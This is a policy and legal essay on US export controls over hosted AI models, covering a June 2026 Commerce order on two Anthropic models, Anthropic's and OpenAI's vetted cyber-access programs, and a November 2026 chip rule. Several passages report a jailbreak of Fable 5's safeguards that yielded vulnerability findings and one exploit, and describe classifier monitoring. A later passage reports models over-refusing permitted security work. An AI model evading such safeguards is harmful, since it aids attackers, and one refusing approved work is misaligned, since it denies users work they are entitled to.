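The distinction between rescinding the rule and not enforcing it affects the Harvard Law Review essay's argument about the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. The control-list entry still existed, but BIS had decided not to enforce it. The essay says BIS had rescinded the rule that was to create such an entry, and therefore calls it unlikely that Commerce could have controlled the models under one instead. Even if enforced, the entry would have been of limited use to Commerce, because it covered weights but not hosted access.

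In mid-November 2026, BIS issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips, which also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). According to the National Law Review (2026), the new rule removes ECCN 4E091, the country tiers, License Exception AIA and the provision that covered models trained abroad on US-controlled chips. BIS scheduled the rule to be published and take effect on 19 November.

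With 4E091 gone, an American developer can send closed weights to most countries without a license, however much computing it used to train them. It still has to check embargoes and restrictions on particular users and uses, and BIS could still send it an is-informed letter. The new rule requires licenses for some chip exports and some uses of the chips' computing power, but the National Law Review's account of it mentions no new control on weights.

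## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

While BIS was leaving the compute threshold unenforced, the Commerce Department controlled two AI models by name. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, an is-informed letter requiring a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The order did not depend on the amount of computing used in training. As under ACE, the need for a license depended on the recipient, but the order distinguished only between foreign persons and everyone else, a much cruder division than ACE's.

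### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on 9 June and said they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen conversations, passed requests about hacking and some other subjects to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had no such screening for cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend networks or maintain critical software.

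Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with concerns about the models, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

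Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported the main terms in a story that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered its own foreign staff and that it was therefore disabling both models for every customer.

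On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a second letter that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in Annex A, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

Commerce withdrew all of the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Reuters saw the withdrawal letter. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security problems proactively. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

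Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 only for a set of US organizations and said it was still coordinating with the government on the other members of Glasswing, including foreign ones. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use the model, even though Anthropic no longer needed a license for any of these organizations. Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That sounds like a system of prior approval, although the president's executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary process for reviewing new models.

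### The difficulty of checking nationality

Anthropic could legally have kept serving American citizens and permanent residents inside the United States. It cut off their access because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time."

To comply with the letter, Anthropic had to know each user's location and legal status. Location mattered because access from abroad counted as an export regardless of who the user was, even an American citizen on a business trip to Paris. Legal status mattered because a British tourist is a foreign person under the EAR, but a Chinese citizen with a green card is not. An IP address can suggest a user's location but not their legal status, and checking passports would wrongly exclude the Chinese green-card holder. Anthropic said the withdrawn product was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so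 even a small error rate would have meant many violations.

Business customers made the problem harder because an American company might have employees in several countries sharing one account, or might build Claude into a product whose users Anthropic never deals with. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised both customers and developers to consider whether they needed internal controls for checking the nationality of AI users.

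Reddie suggested that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It certainly made the order more visible, but the practical explanation is sufficient. With several months' notice, Anthropic could probably have collected identity documents from those who wanted access, but it had only an evening.

The second letter largely removed the problem for Mythos 5, because Anthropic no longer had to ask about a user's citizenship, but whether the user worked for a listed organization. This is much easier when a model has a small number of known customers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was more dangerous if it reached the wrong person, but the government could see who would receive it, which may also explain why it came back first.

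### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the June 12 letter. The first is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. This section allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

A new model with unusual hacking ability could plausibly be such a technology. The harder issue is procedure. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick questions about it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires before the government identifies an emerging technology and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process.

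Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. He said the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that license applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but is-informed letters do not require their sign-off. His answer describes BIS's practice with these letters but leaves open whether Commerce can use one to control an emerging technology without first completing the process in the statute.

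The second ground is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, under which BIS can tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that the item will be used by, or diverted to, military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's order covered every foreign person, including a software developer in Toronto and a British researcher on Anthropic's staff, and the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use.

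The government's best argument for requiring licenses worldwide is that a ban limited to Russia would be easy to evade. A Russian intelligence service could open an account through a front company in Germany or borrow an employee's login in Canada. Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" when he withdrew the order, which suggests that Commerce had this problem in mind. But the risk of diversion is a better reason to check suspicious accounts than to require a license for everyone. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk from foreign military intelligence had a factual basis in the public record, but it found no precedent for using that risk to require licenses worldwide.

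Is-informed letters usually cover much less than the June order did. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* gives as its main example Commerce telling chip companies that they need a license to supply particular customers in China. Such letters often come before a public rule. Mayer Brown pointed to 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, as an alternative for AI models. BIS could have used it to publish the technical features that worried the government, so that every developer could check its own models against them.

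Semafor reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials worried that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. That motive would fit section 744.22 much better than the Amazon report does, but Semafor could not establish which group it was or how it gained access. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, noted that the account came from a single source and that Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue. The account is weak support for the order unless Commerce publishes more.

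### Whether hosted access is an export

Commerce also had to show that someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. In the letter, it treated sending or taking a model out of the country, or releasing it to a foreign person, as an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model.

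Export law fits the weights best, but Fable 5's weights never left the servers, so a control on them would not have affected ordinary users. It would have affected foreign employees who handle the weights, and the government has a fairly strong legal position for applying it to them. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might keep out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. The 2025 rule had exempted most such foreign employees from its control on weights, and Commerce did the same for Mythos 5 in its second letter.

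Commerce's own past statements weakened its case as it applied to ordinary users. According to Mayer Brown, BIS's 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions on hosted software were still on its website after the order. The Harvard Law Review essay also cites a 2016 rule on the meaning of "release," in which BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that potential access does not reveal the underlying technology. Someone can use Fable 5 and read its answers without seeing the model itself. In January, the House had also passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power.

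Commerce could reply that repeated access can amount to receiving the model. In distillation, a developer asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of distilling its models. At the launch, it said that distilling Fable 5 could spread near-frontier abilities without the safeguards, and one of the model's classifiers looks for distillation attempts.

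The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing model access to sharing object code. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program with a lot of effort, yet the definition of a deemed export excludes object code. The essay argues that if the possibility of slow reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model one either.

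The comparison is persuasive for foreign nationals inside the United States but less so for users abroad, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports. An American company that emails object code to Germany has still exported software. The older opinions on hosted software offer a better argument for users abroad. Distillation is a poor reason to restrict everybody, since a student who asks Fable 5 for help with an essay extracts almost nothing from the model. The risk of distillation would better support a limit on very heavy use or a ban on particular laboratories.

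The argument from outputs avoids some of these problems. Rozenshtein argues that a model's answer could be "technology" if it helps someone develop or use a controlled hacking tool, and the user clearly receives the answer. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick controlled the models themselves, without mentioning outputs or any item they might help make. It adds that answers the model has not yet written provide at most potential access.

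The 2021 rule shows what an outputs-based control would involve. Suppose an engineer at a private company in Munich asks Mythos 5 how to write an exploit for a particular flaw. Unpublished instructions can fall under ECCN 4E001.c, but the finished exploit is EAR99, so Anthropic might need authorization to send the instructions but not the exploit. ACE could provide that authorization, because Germany is outside Country Groups D and E. If the engineer were responsible for fixing the flaw, Note 1 would take the instructions off the control list.

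The theory therefore gives Commerce a link to the control list, but the relief that BIS wrote for the same kind of information would then apply too. Commerce could override that relief with an is-informed letter, but it would need a separate legal ground for the letter. An outputs-based control would still suit Anthropic's systems better than a nationality test, because the classifiers already sort requests by subject.

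Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was published and so outside the EAR. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this plausible, but the argument seems weak because Anthropic had made the service widely available, not the model.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

A court nearly had to rule on some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. In its complaint, quoted in NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential." It asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction against its enforcement. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

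Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials," which Congress protects from controls under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute behind US sanctions. This claim would have mattered more if the government had relied on its sanctions powers, which already reach some cloud services for Russia. But Lutnick had cited export control law, which the Harvard Law Review essay describes as lacking that protection.

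Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether hosted access is an export. Commerce could send another letter claiming that it is, and the next developer would have no court decision to rely on.

### The dispute over the risk

The government's security case starts with Anthropic's own earlier statement that models of this class could make cyberattacks substantially easier and cheaper. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, so only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Anthropic also disclosed at the launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress, in a brief test, toward a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked behavior. An official who then heard that Amazon had found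 a way past the safeguards had good reason to take the report seriously, and could not easily have judged within a day how much blocked behavior the method unlocked.

Officials also said they had tried persuasion first. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said the government had warned Anthropic and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort," according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic told Axios the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have approved the release before they learned of the flaw.

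Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. If so, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners denied them very little in this instance, particularly since Kimi is open-source, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

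Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its account of the evidence changed somewhat. On 12 June it described a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and on 30 June it added the exploit. The tests covered only what Amazon had reported, so they are good evidence that this bypass was minor but weaker evidence about what a more persistent attacker could have obtained.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Kessler had pointed to the same center when House members asked who in the department assessed such risks. Safeguards that are strong overall can still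 have a serious gap, but Commerce has not published an evaluation showing that the reported method exposed one.

Hoefer traces the disagreement to two theories of control. On the incremental view, the government should act only when a model gives an adversary something it could not get elsewhere, while on the capability view a dangerous ability is enough. Anthropic was arguing from the incremental view. Hoefer also takes the capability view seriously, because nobody can recall an ability once it has spread, and proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may arrive too late. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so the capability view would cover far more models than the two Lutnick named.

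Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that it had nearly 150 signatories by 16 June. They wrote that models like Mythos were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that the bypass had only enabled a secure review of code. Stamos told Axios that the order set a precedent against American models doing defensive research. The order still allowed Americans to use the models for such work, but the shutdown prevented them from doing so for more than two weeks.

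The order also affected friendly governments. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, many close allies were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. They lost that help while attackers could keep using other models.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued more broadly that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is true of weights that have been copied, but it is a weak objection to controls on hosted access. Anthropic turned off both models worldwide within hours, which no exporter could do with goods it had already shipped. The order failed at sorting users because Anthropic did not know enough about the people using the models.

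Some critics suspected the government was singling Anthropic out. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers. Kessler told the House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. A published standard would have made that easier to believe and helped other developers predict when they would receive a similar letter. Kessler instead said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

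### The order compared with ACE

The table compares access to the two models with the sale of a listed hacking tool that contains no encryption, assuming the seller has no reason to expect unauthorized use and no other restriction applies.

| Recipient | Hacking tool under ACE | Either model from 12 June | Mythos 5 from 26 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company in Munich | No license | License | License |
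| German government's incident response team | No license | License | License |
| Bank in Shanghai | No license | License | License |
| Router maker in Hangzhou, to reproduce a reported flaw | No license | License | License |
| Chinese engineer on Anthropic's staff in San Francisco | No license, unless acting for China's government | License | No license |
| British employee of a company in Annex A | No license | License | No license |
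| Russian intelligence service | License | License | License |

ACE and the order lead to the same result only for the intelligence service, the recipient in the table that section 744.22 describes most clearly. The order had no country groups, so an ally's government needed the same license as an adversary's. It also had no favored types of recipient and no exception for people fixing a flaw or responding to an attack.

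The difference is surprising because a company that ships a tool to a bank in Shanghai has to trust the bank from then on, while Anthropic can cut off a customer at any time. Mythos 5 can do much more than a single penetration-testing product, which is a reason to choose its users more carefully, but not a good reason to treat a German response team like a Russian intelligence service.

Annex A introduced some distinctions among recipients, but it did so by naming organizations that the government had accepted in advance, whereas ACE distinguishes recipients by type of institution. A list of names protects better against a hospital or bank that is working for someone else, but a suitable organization must wait for officials to add it. Anthropic described the first group as US organizations, so a foreign citizen employed by one of them could use Mythos 5, while a power company in an allied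 country could not.

The main argument for the order's bluntness is speed. BIS took seven years to get from its 2015 proposal on hacking tools to the final text of ACE, and officials who believed a dangerous model was already public could not wait for a rule. But an is-informed letter can include exceptions. Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted organizations, and his first could have done the same. It could also have exempted allied governments by referring to BIS's existing country groups.

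## Access to cyber-capable models for vetted customers only

Anthropic was choosing who could use its strongest cyber models before the government drew up Annex A. In early April it started Project Glasswing, which gave roughly 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not released this earlier model to the public because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. OpenAI runs a similar program, and both companies now take applications from many more customers. They set their own criteria, though the US government takes part in some decisions.

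### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing's first members were large partners and over 40 other organizations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source code. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members and reported that the existing ones had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. Press reports such as CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* repeated the figure of 150, which counts only the new members. The total would have been about 200 once all the newcomers had met Anthropic's security requirements.

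Anthropic chose members by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The June group included power, water, healthcare and communications organizations, as well as vendors whose software many others rely on. Its members came from more than 15 countries, so defenders outside the United States could join, at least until Commerce's order of 12 June.

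Members also worked under looser controls than ordinary customers. *Project Glasswing*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card, describes classifiers that monitored members' use of Mythos Preview for misuse but did not block anything. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on having chosen the right members.

### The executive order and OpenAI's limited release

On the day Anthropic announced the expansion, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses those tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models."

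The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with the government to choose those partners. Under a separate section, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA had to help critical-infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

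The executive order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing, but ten days later Commerce imposed a license requirement on Anthropic. This did not conflict with the order, because Commerce relied on export law and the order left agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. Still, a developer deciding whether to volunteer now had reason to wonder what would happen if it declined. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but noted how much institutional machinery it created.

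OpenAI faced that decision on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models only to a small group of trusted partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* put the number at around 20 organizations.

Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were participating. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer. TechSpot attributed the request to concerns in two White House offices and said it was unclear what criteria they were using. If Bloomberg's report was right, officials had more control than the executive order provided for. The order describes choosing partners jointly, and the 60-day period for designing the framework had not ended.

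OpenAI objected to making restricted access the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, global partners and others. The company accepted the limits as the fastest route to a wider release. Ordinary customers later got GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic described a need among hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers, and Glasswing was far too small to meet it. To address this need, Anthropic runs a program in which customers apply for weaker cyber safeguards. In October 2026, it extended the program to Mythos models and divided it into three tiers, as described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

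| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits and offensive tools | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank networks | Organizations | Up to 25 |

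Individuals, including independent researchers and bug-bounty hunters, verify their identity with a government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. They also attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the credentials that let software use the model) at least every seven days.

Red Team Access also requires applicants to attest to background checks and company-controlled devices, and to supply evidence of their work. A small testing firm, for example, needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognized certificates, and a recent client reference, test report or statement of work. Government red teams can apply too, and Anthropic does not say that they must be American.

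Anthropic reviews every applicant for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government." Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models.

Anthropic requires data retention to monitor for misuse, although it exempts some organizations. In every tier, it prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It says it can narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. A customer can also lose access for using it to serve clients without separate approval. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the program's rules describe no appeal.

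An earlier October version of Anthropic's program page gave more detail on why the company might refuse an organization. According to that version, Anthropic considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel the applicant to share access, and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

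### OpenAI's Daybreak program

OpenAI began with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* described as "an identity and trust-based framework." The program is now part of Daybreak, the company's line of cybersecurity products. In August OpenAI divided access into two levels, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as developing exploits.

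OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported how often the company's models complied with advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together, at different access levels. GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.5 percent of the time with standard safeguards and 2 percent with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work and available through Red, complied 95 percent of the time. Blue removes the filters outside the model, but the model itself still refuses most of these requests. OpenAI ran the test itself. The test covered only advanced requests, so it does not measure how much Blue helps with routine tasks such as analyzing malware.

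OpenAI judges applicants on identity, risk, intended use and their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." It may ask about their cybersecurity capabilities and the work they plan to do. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals. Governments have their own application form, which OpenAI does not describe as limited to the United States. Red is for businesses, with occasional exceptions for individuals. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys.

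OpenAI says it monitors members' use and holds them to legal attestations and a policy against cyber abuse. Its guide to Daybreak explains how customers get access and switch it on, but not how they might lose it or challenge a decision.

OpenAI was stricter still with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" cybersecurity level in its safety policy. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explained that such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Fortune (2026), only a small group of "alpha testers" had full use of Astra's cyber abilities at first. They included the US government and others responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organizations, so outsiders could not tell whether any were foreign.

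Before the launch, OpenAI said that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. By late November, however, a Blue user could get fewer refusals from Astra only inside an organization that also had Red approval, and for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra the organization had to enable Red itself. An independent researcher with Blue therefore had the same Astra as the general public. Another model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval even for Red members.

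### The companies' criteria compared with ACE

The companies' vetting covers many of the same questions as ACE but often leads to different answers. The table omits ACE's relief for disclosure and incident response, and covers only cases where nobody has reason to expect unauthorized use.

| Applicant | Hacking tool under ACE | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or hospital | Favored by type, even in China | Can apply, with no automatic approval | Can apply, with no automatic approval |
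| State-owned power company in Jordan | License | Can apply; infrastructure operators are among the intended users | Can apply |
| Government security team | License if from a group D country, with narrow relief for Israel and Taiwan | Can apply | Can apply |
| Independent researcher | No license in most countries, but usually a license in China | Defense Access only | Blue only, apart from exceptions |

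Being allowed to apply for access is much weaker than not needing a license, since either company can refuse an applicant. Applicants also need an account first, so the companies' ordinary limits on where they sell their services apply.

ACE and Glasswing differ most clearly on the power company. ACE restricts it as a government end user, while Anthropic selected utilities for Glasswing because so many people depend on them. Both positions are reasonable given the risks each was meant to address. BIS was worried that the buyer might misuse the tool, and Anthropic was also thinking about attacks on the buyer. Both concerns can apply to the same utility, since it can be a valuable target and also belong to a government that spies on its critics.

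The companies are generally more flexible about defensive work than ACE's carve-outs are. BIS expects the recipient to be responsible for the repair, but Anthropic's Defense Access does not require this. Defense Access also covers building systems to detect future attacks, and it names bug-bounty hunters, whom BIS left out of its examples of qualifying recipients. However, it does not cover developing exploits, while Note 1 allows a researcher to share unpublished exploit methods with the people fixing the flaw.

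OpenAI's policy forbids compromising the "integrity, confidentiality, or availability" of an information system without authorization, which is nearly the wording of ACE's paragraph (c)(5). An exporter using ACE judges the risk of unauthorized use from what it knows on the day it ships the tool, while OpenAI can keep judging that risk for as long as the customer uses the service.

### What a provider can do after approval

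Suppose a testing firm in Warsaw has both an American hacking tool, shipped to it under ACE, and Red Team Access to Claude. One of its testers decides to attack a former client. The tool's American seller will probably never know if he uses it, but if he uses Claude, his prompts pass through Anthropic's classifiers, which may block them or flag them for a person to review. Anthropic can then cut the firm back to Defense Access or end its access.

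OpenAI described how this can work when it previewed GPT-5.6. A classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause while a larger model reads the conversation, and it withholds the answer if that model judges the answer disallowed. A flag can also prompt a review of the customer's other conversations. This review helps because a single request to break into a login page looks much the same whether it comes from a hired tester or a criminal.

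A provider can also change the terms after customers join. OpenAI's hardware-key requirement applied to people who had already joined, and from 15 December Anthropic will stop Defense Access members from using long-lived API keys. A seller that has already shipped a program lacks this control over how the buyer protects it.

Hosted access also lets a provider sell a model's results without letting the customer use the model directly. Anthropic said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behavior occurs when users can prompt the model directly. It therefore put Mythos 5 inside a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. A hospital could use this product to repair its software but could not ask the model for an exploit. The list could still help an attacker who had obtained someone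 else's code, so Anthropic allows scans only of code the customer owns.

These controls have limits. If the Warsaw tester has already saved a working exploit, closing his account does not remove his copy. Logs are less useful when customers are exempt from data retention. Neither company can easily tell whether a client agreed to a test, and Anthropic accepts the applicant's confirmation that someone with authority will approve each test. OpenAI concedes in its application form that it does not expect identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse.

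Companies that vet customers also have a commercial interest in approving them. Fortune reported that OpenAI considers defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue. OpenAI says buying its services does not guarantee Daybreak access, but nobody outside the company can check how it treats a large customer with a weak application.

### Complaints about who is left out

Security researchers complained that the models refused even approved users too often. OpenAI acknowledged the problem with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which complied with only 57.3 percent of the advanced requests in its test. OpenAI presented GPT-5.6-Cyber as the response. Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block permitted work while it tries to reduce false alarms.

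In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a researcher said that OpenAI kept rejecting him after he had passed its identity check, although Anthropic had verified him instantly. He suspected a bug and said support staff had told him they could not escalate the case. This is one person's account, but it shows what can go wrong when a company offers no clear route of appeal. An exporter unsure about ACE can at least read the rule and apply to BIS for a license.

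Independent researchers have the strongest grounds for complaint, since neither company lets them apply for its most permissive level. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's program with the checks banks run on their customers, including extra scrutiny for high-risk ones. A business can satisfy that scrutiny with audits and registrations that a person working alone does not have. The two companies' caution is understandable, because an individual has no employer to supervise the work, but some people who find serious flaws work alone.

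The staggered release of Astra also frustrated ordinary users. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and promised broader access soon. More access for defenders abroad who want Anthropic's highest tier also depends on the US government. Anthropic said in October that it was still working with the government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and internationally.

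## The November 2026 chip rule: recipients and compute combined

A company that Anthropic or OpenAI turns down can still rent chips to train its own model or run an open-weight one. Many Chinese companies rented them. In October 2023, BIS began requiring a license to send advanced chips to a third country for a company headquartered in China, but it did not clearly say whether this covered renting time on chips someone else owned. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, as data centers there served customers in China.

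The US government responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026. Its main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers containing them. The supplier needs a license if it knows that the receiving data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of computing capacity to or for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China.

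The data center can be in any foreign country, including a close ally. The section does not cover data centers in the United States because chips installed there have not been exported.

Whether the section applies therefore depends on both the recipient and the amount of compute. It does not apply to a German carmaker that rents 10,000 chips abroad for its own use, or to a Chinese carmaker that rents 100.

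### Converting the threshold into chips

BIS measures capacity in "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. "Aggregate TPP" is the total for all the chips in a group. The table uses the National Law Review's figures.

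| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Suppose a data center in Osaka has 5,000 H100s and one Chinese customer, a company headquartered in Shanghai. If the company rents 750 of the chips, it has access to 750 × 15,832 = 11,874,000 units, and section 744.24 does not require a license. If it rents 760, it has access to 12,032,320 units, and anyone who knowingly supplies the chips for that use needs a license.

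A smaller data center could need a license even below the threshold. The 2023 control covers chips exported "for" a restricted company, and BIS now interprets this to include a company that remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing capacity. If the Osaka center had only 1,000 H100s and the Shanghai company rented 600, the company's 9.5 million units would be under the threshold, but its 60 percent share would bring the chips under the 2023 control.

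The AI Diffusion Rule counted all the operations used to train a model, whereas section 744.24 counts the capacity available at one time. At 40 percent of capacity, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that triggered the 2025 control on weights. The same chips could complete the main training of DeepSeek's V3 in about four months. The limit therefore makes it hard to train a very large model at a single data center, but still allows training a model like V3.

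WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed 26.9 million units per customer per year without a license, more than twice as much. The new threshold is also fixed, so it allows fewer chips as each chip gets faster.

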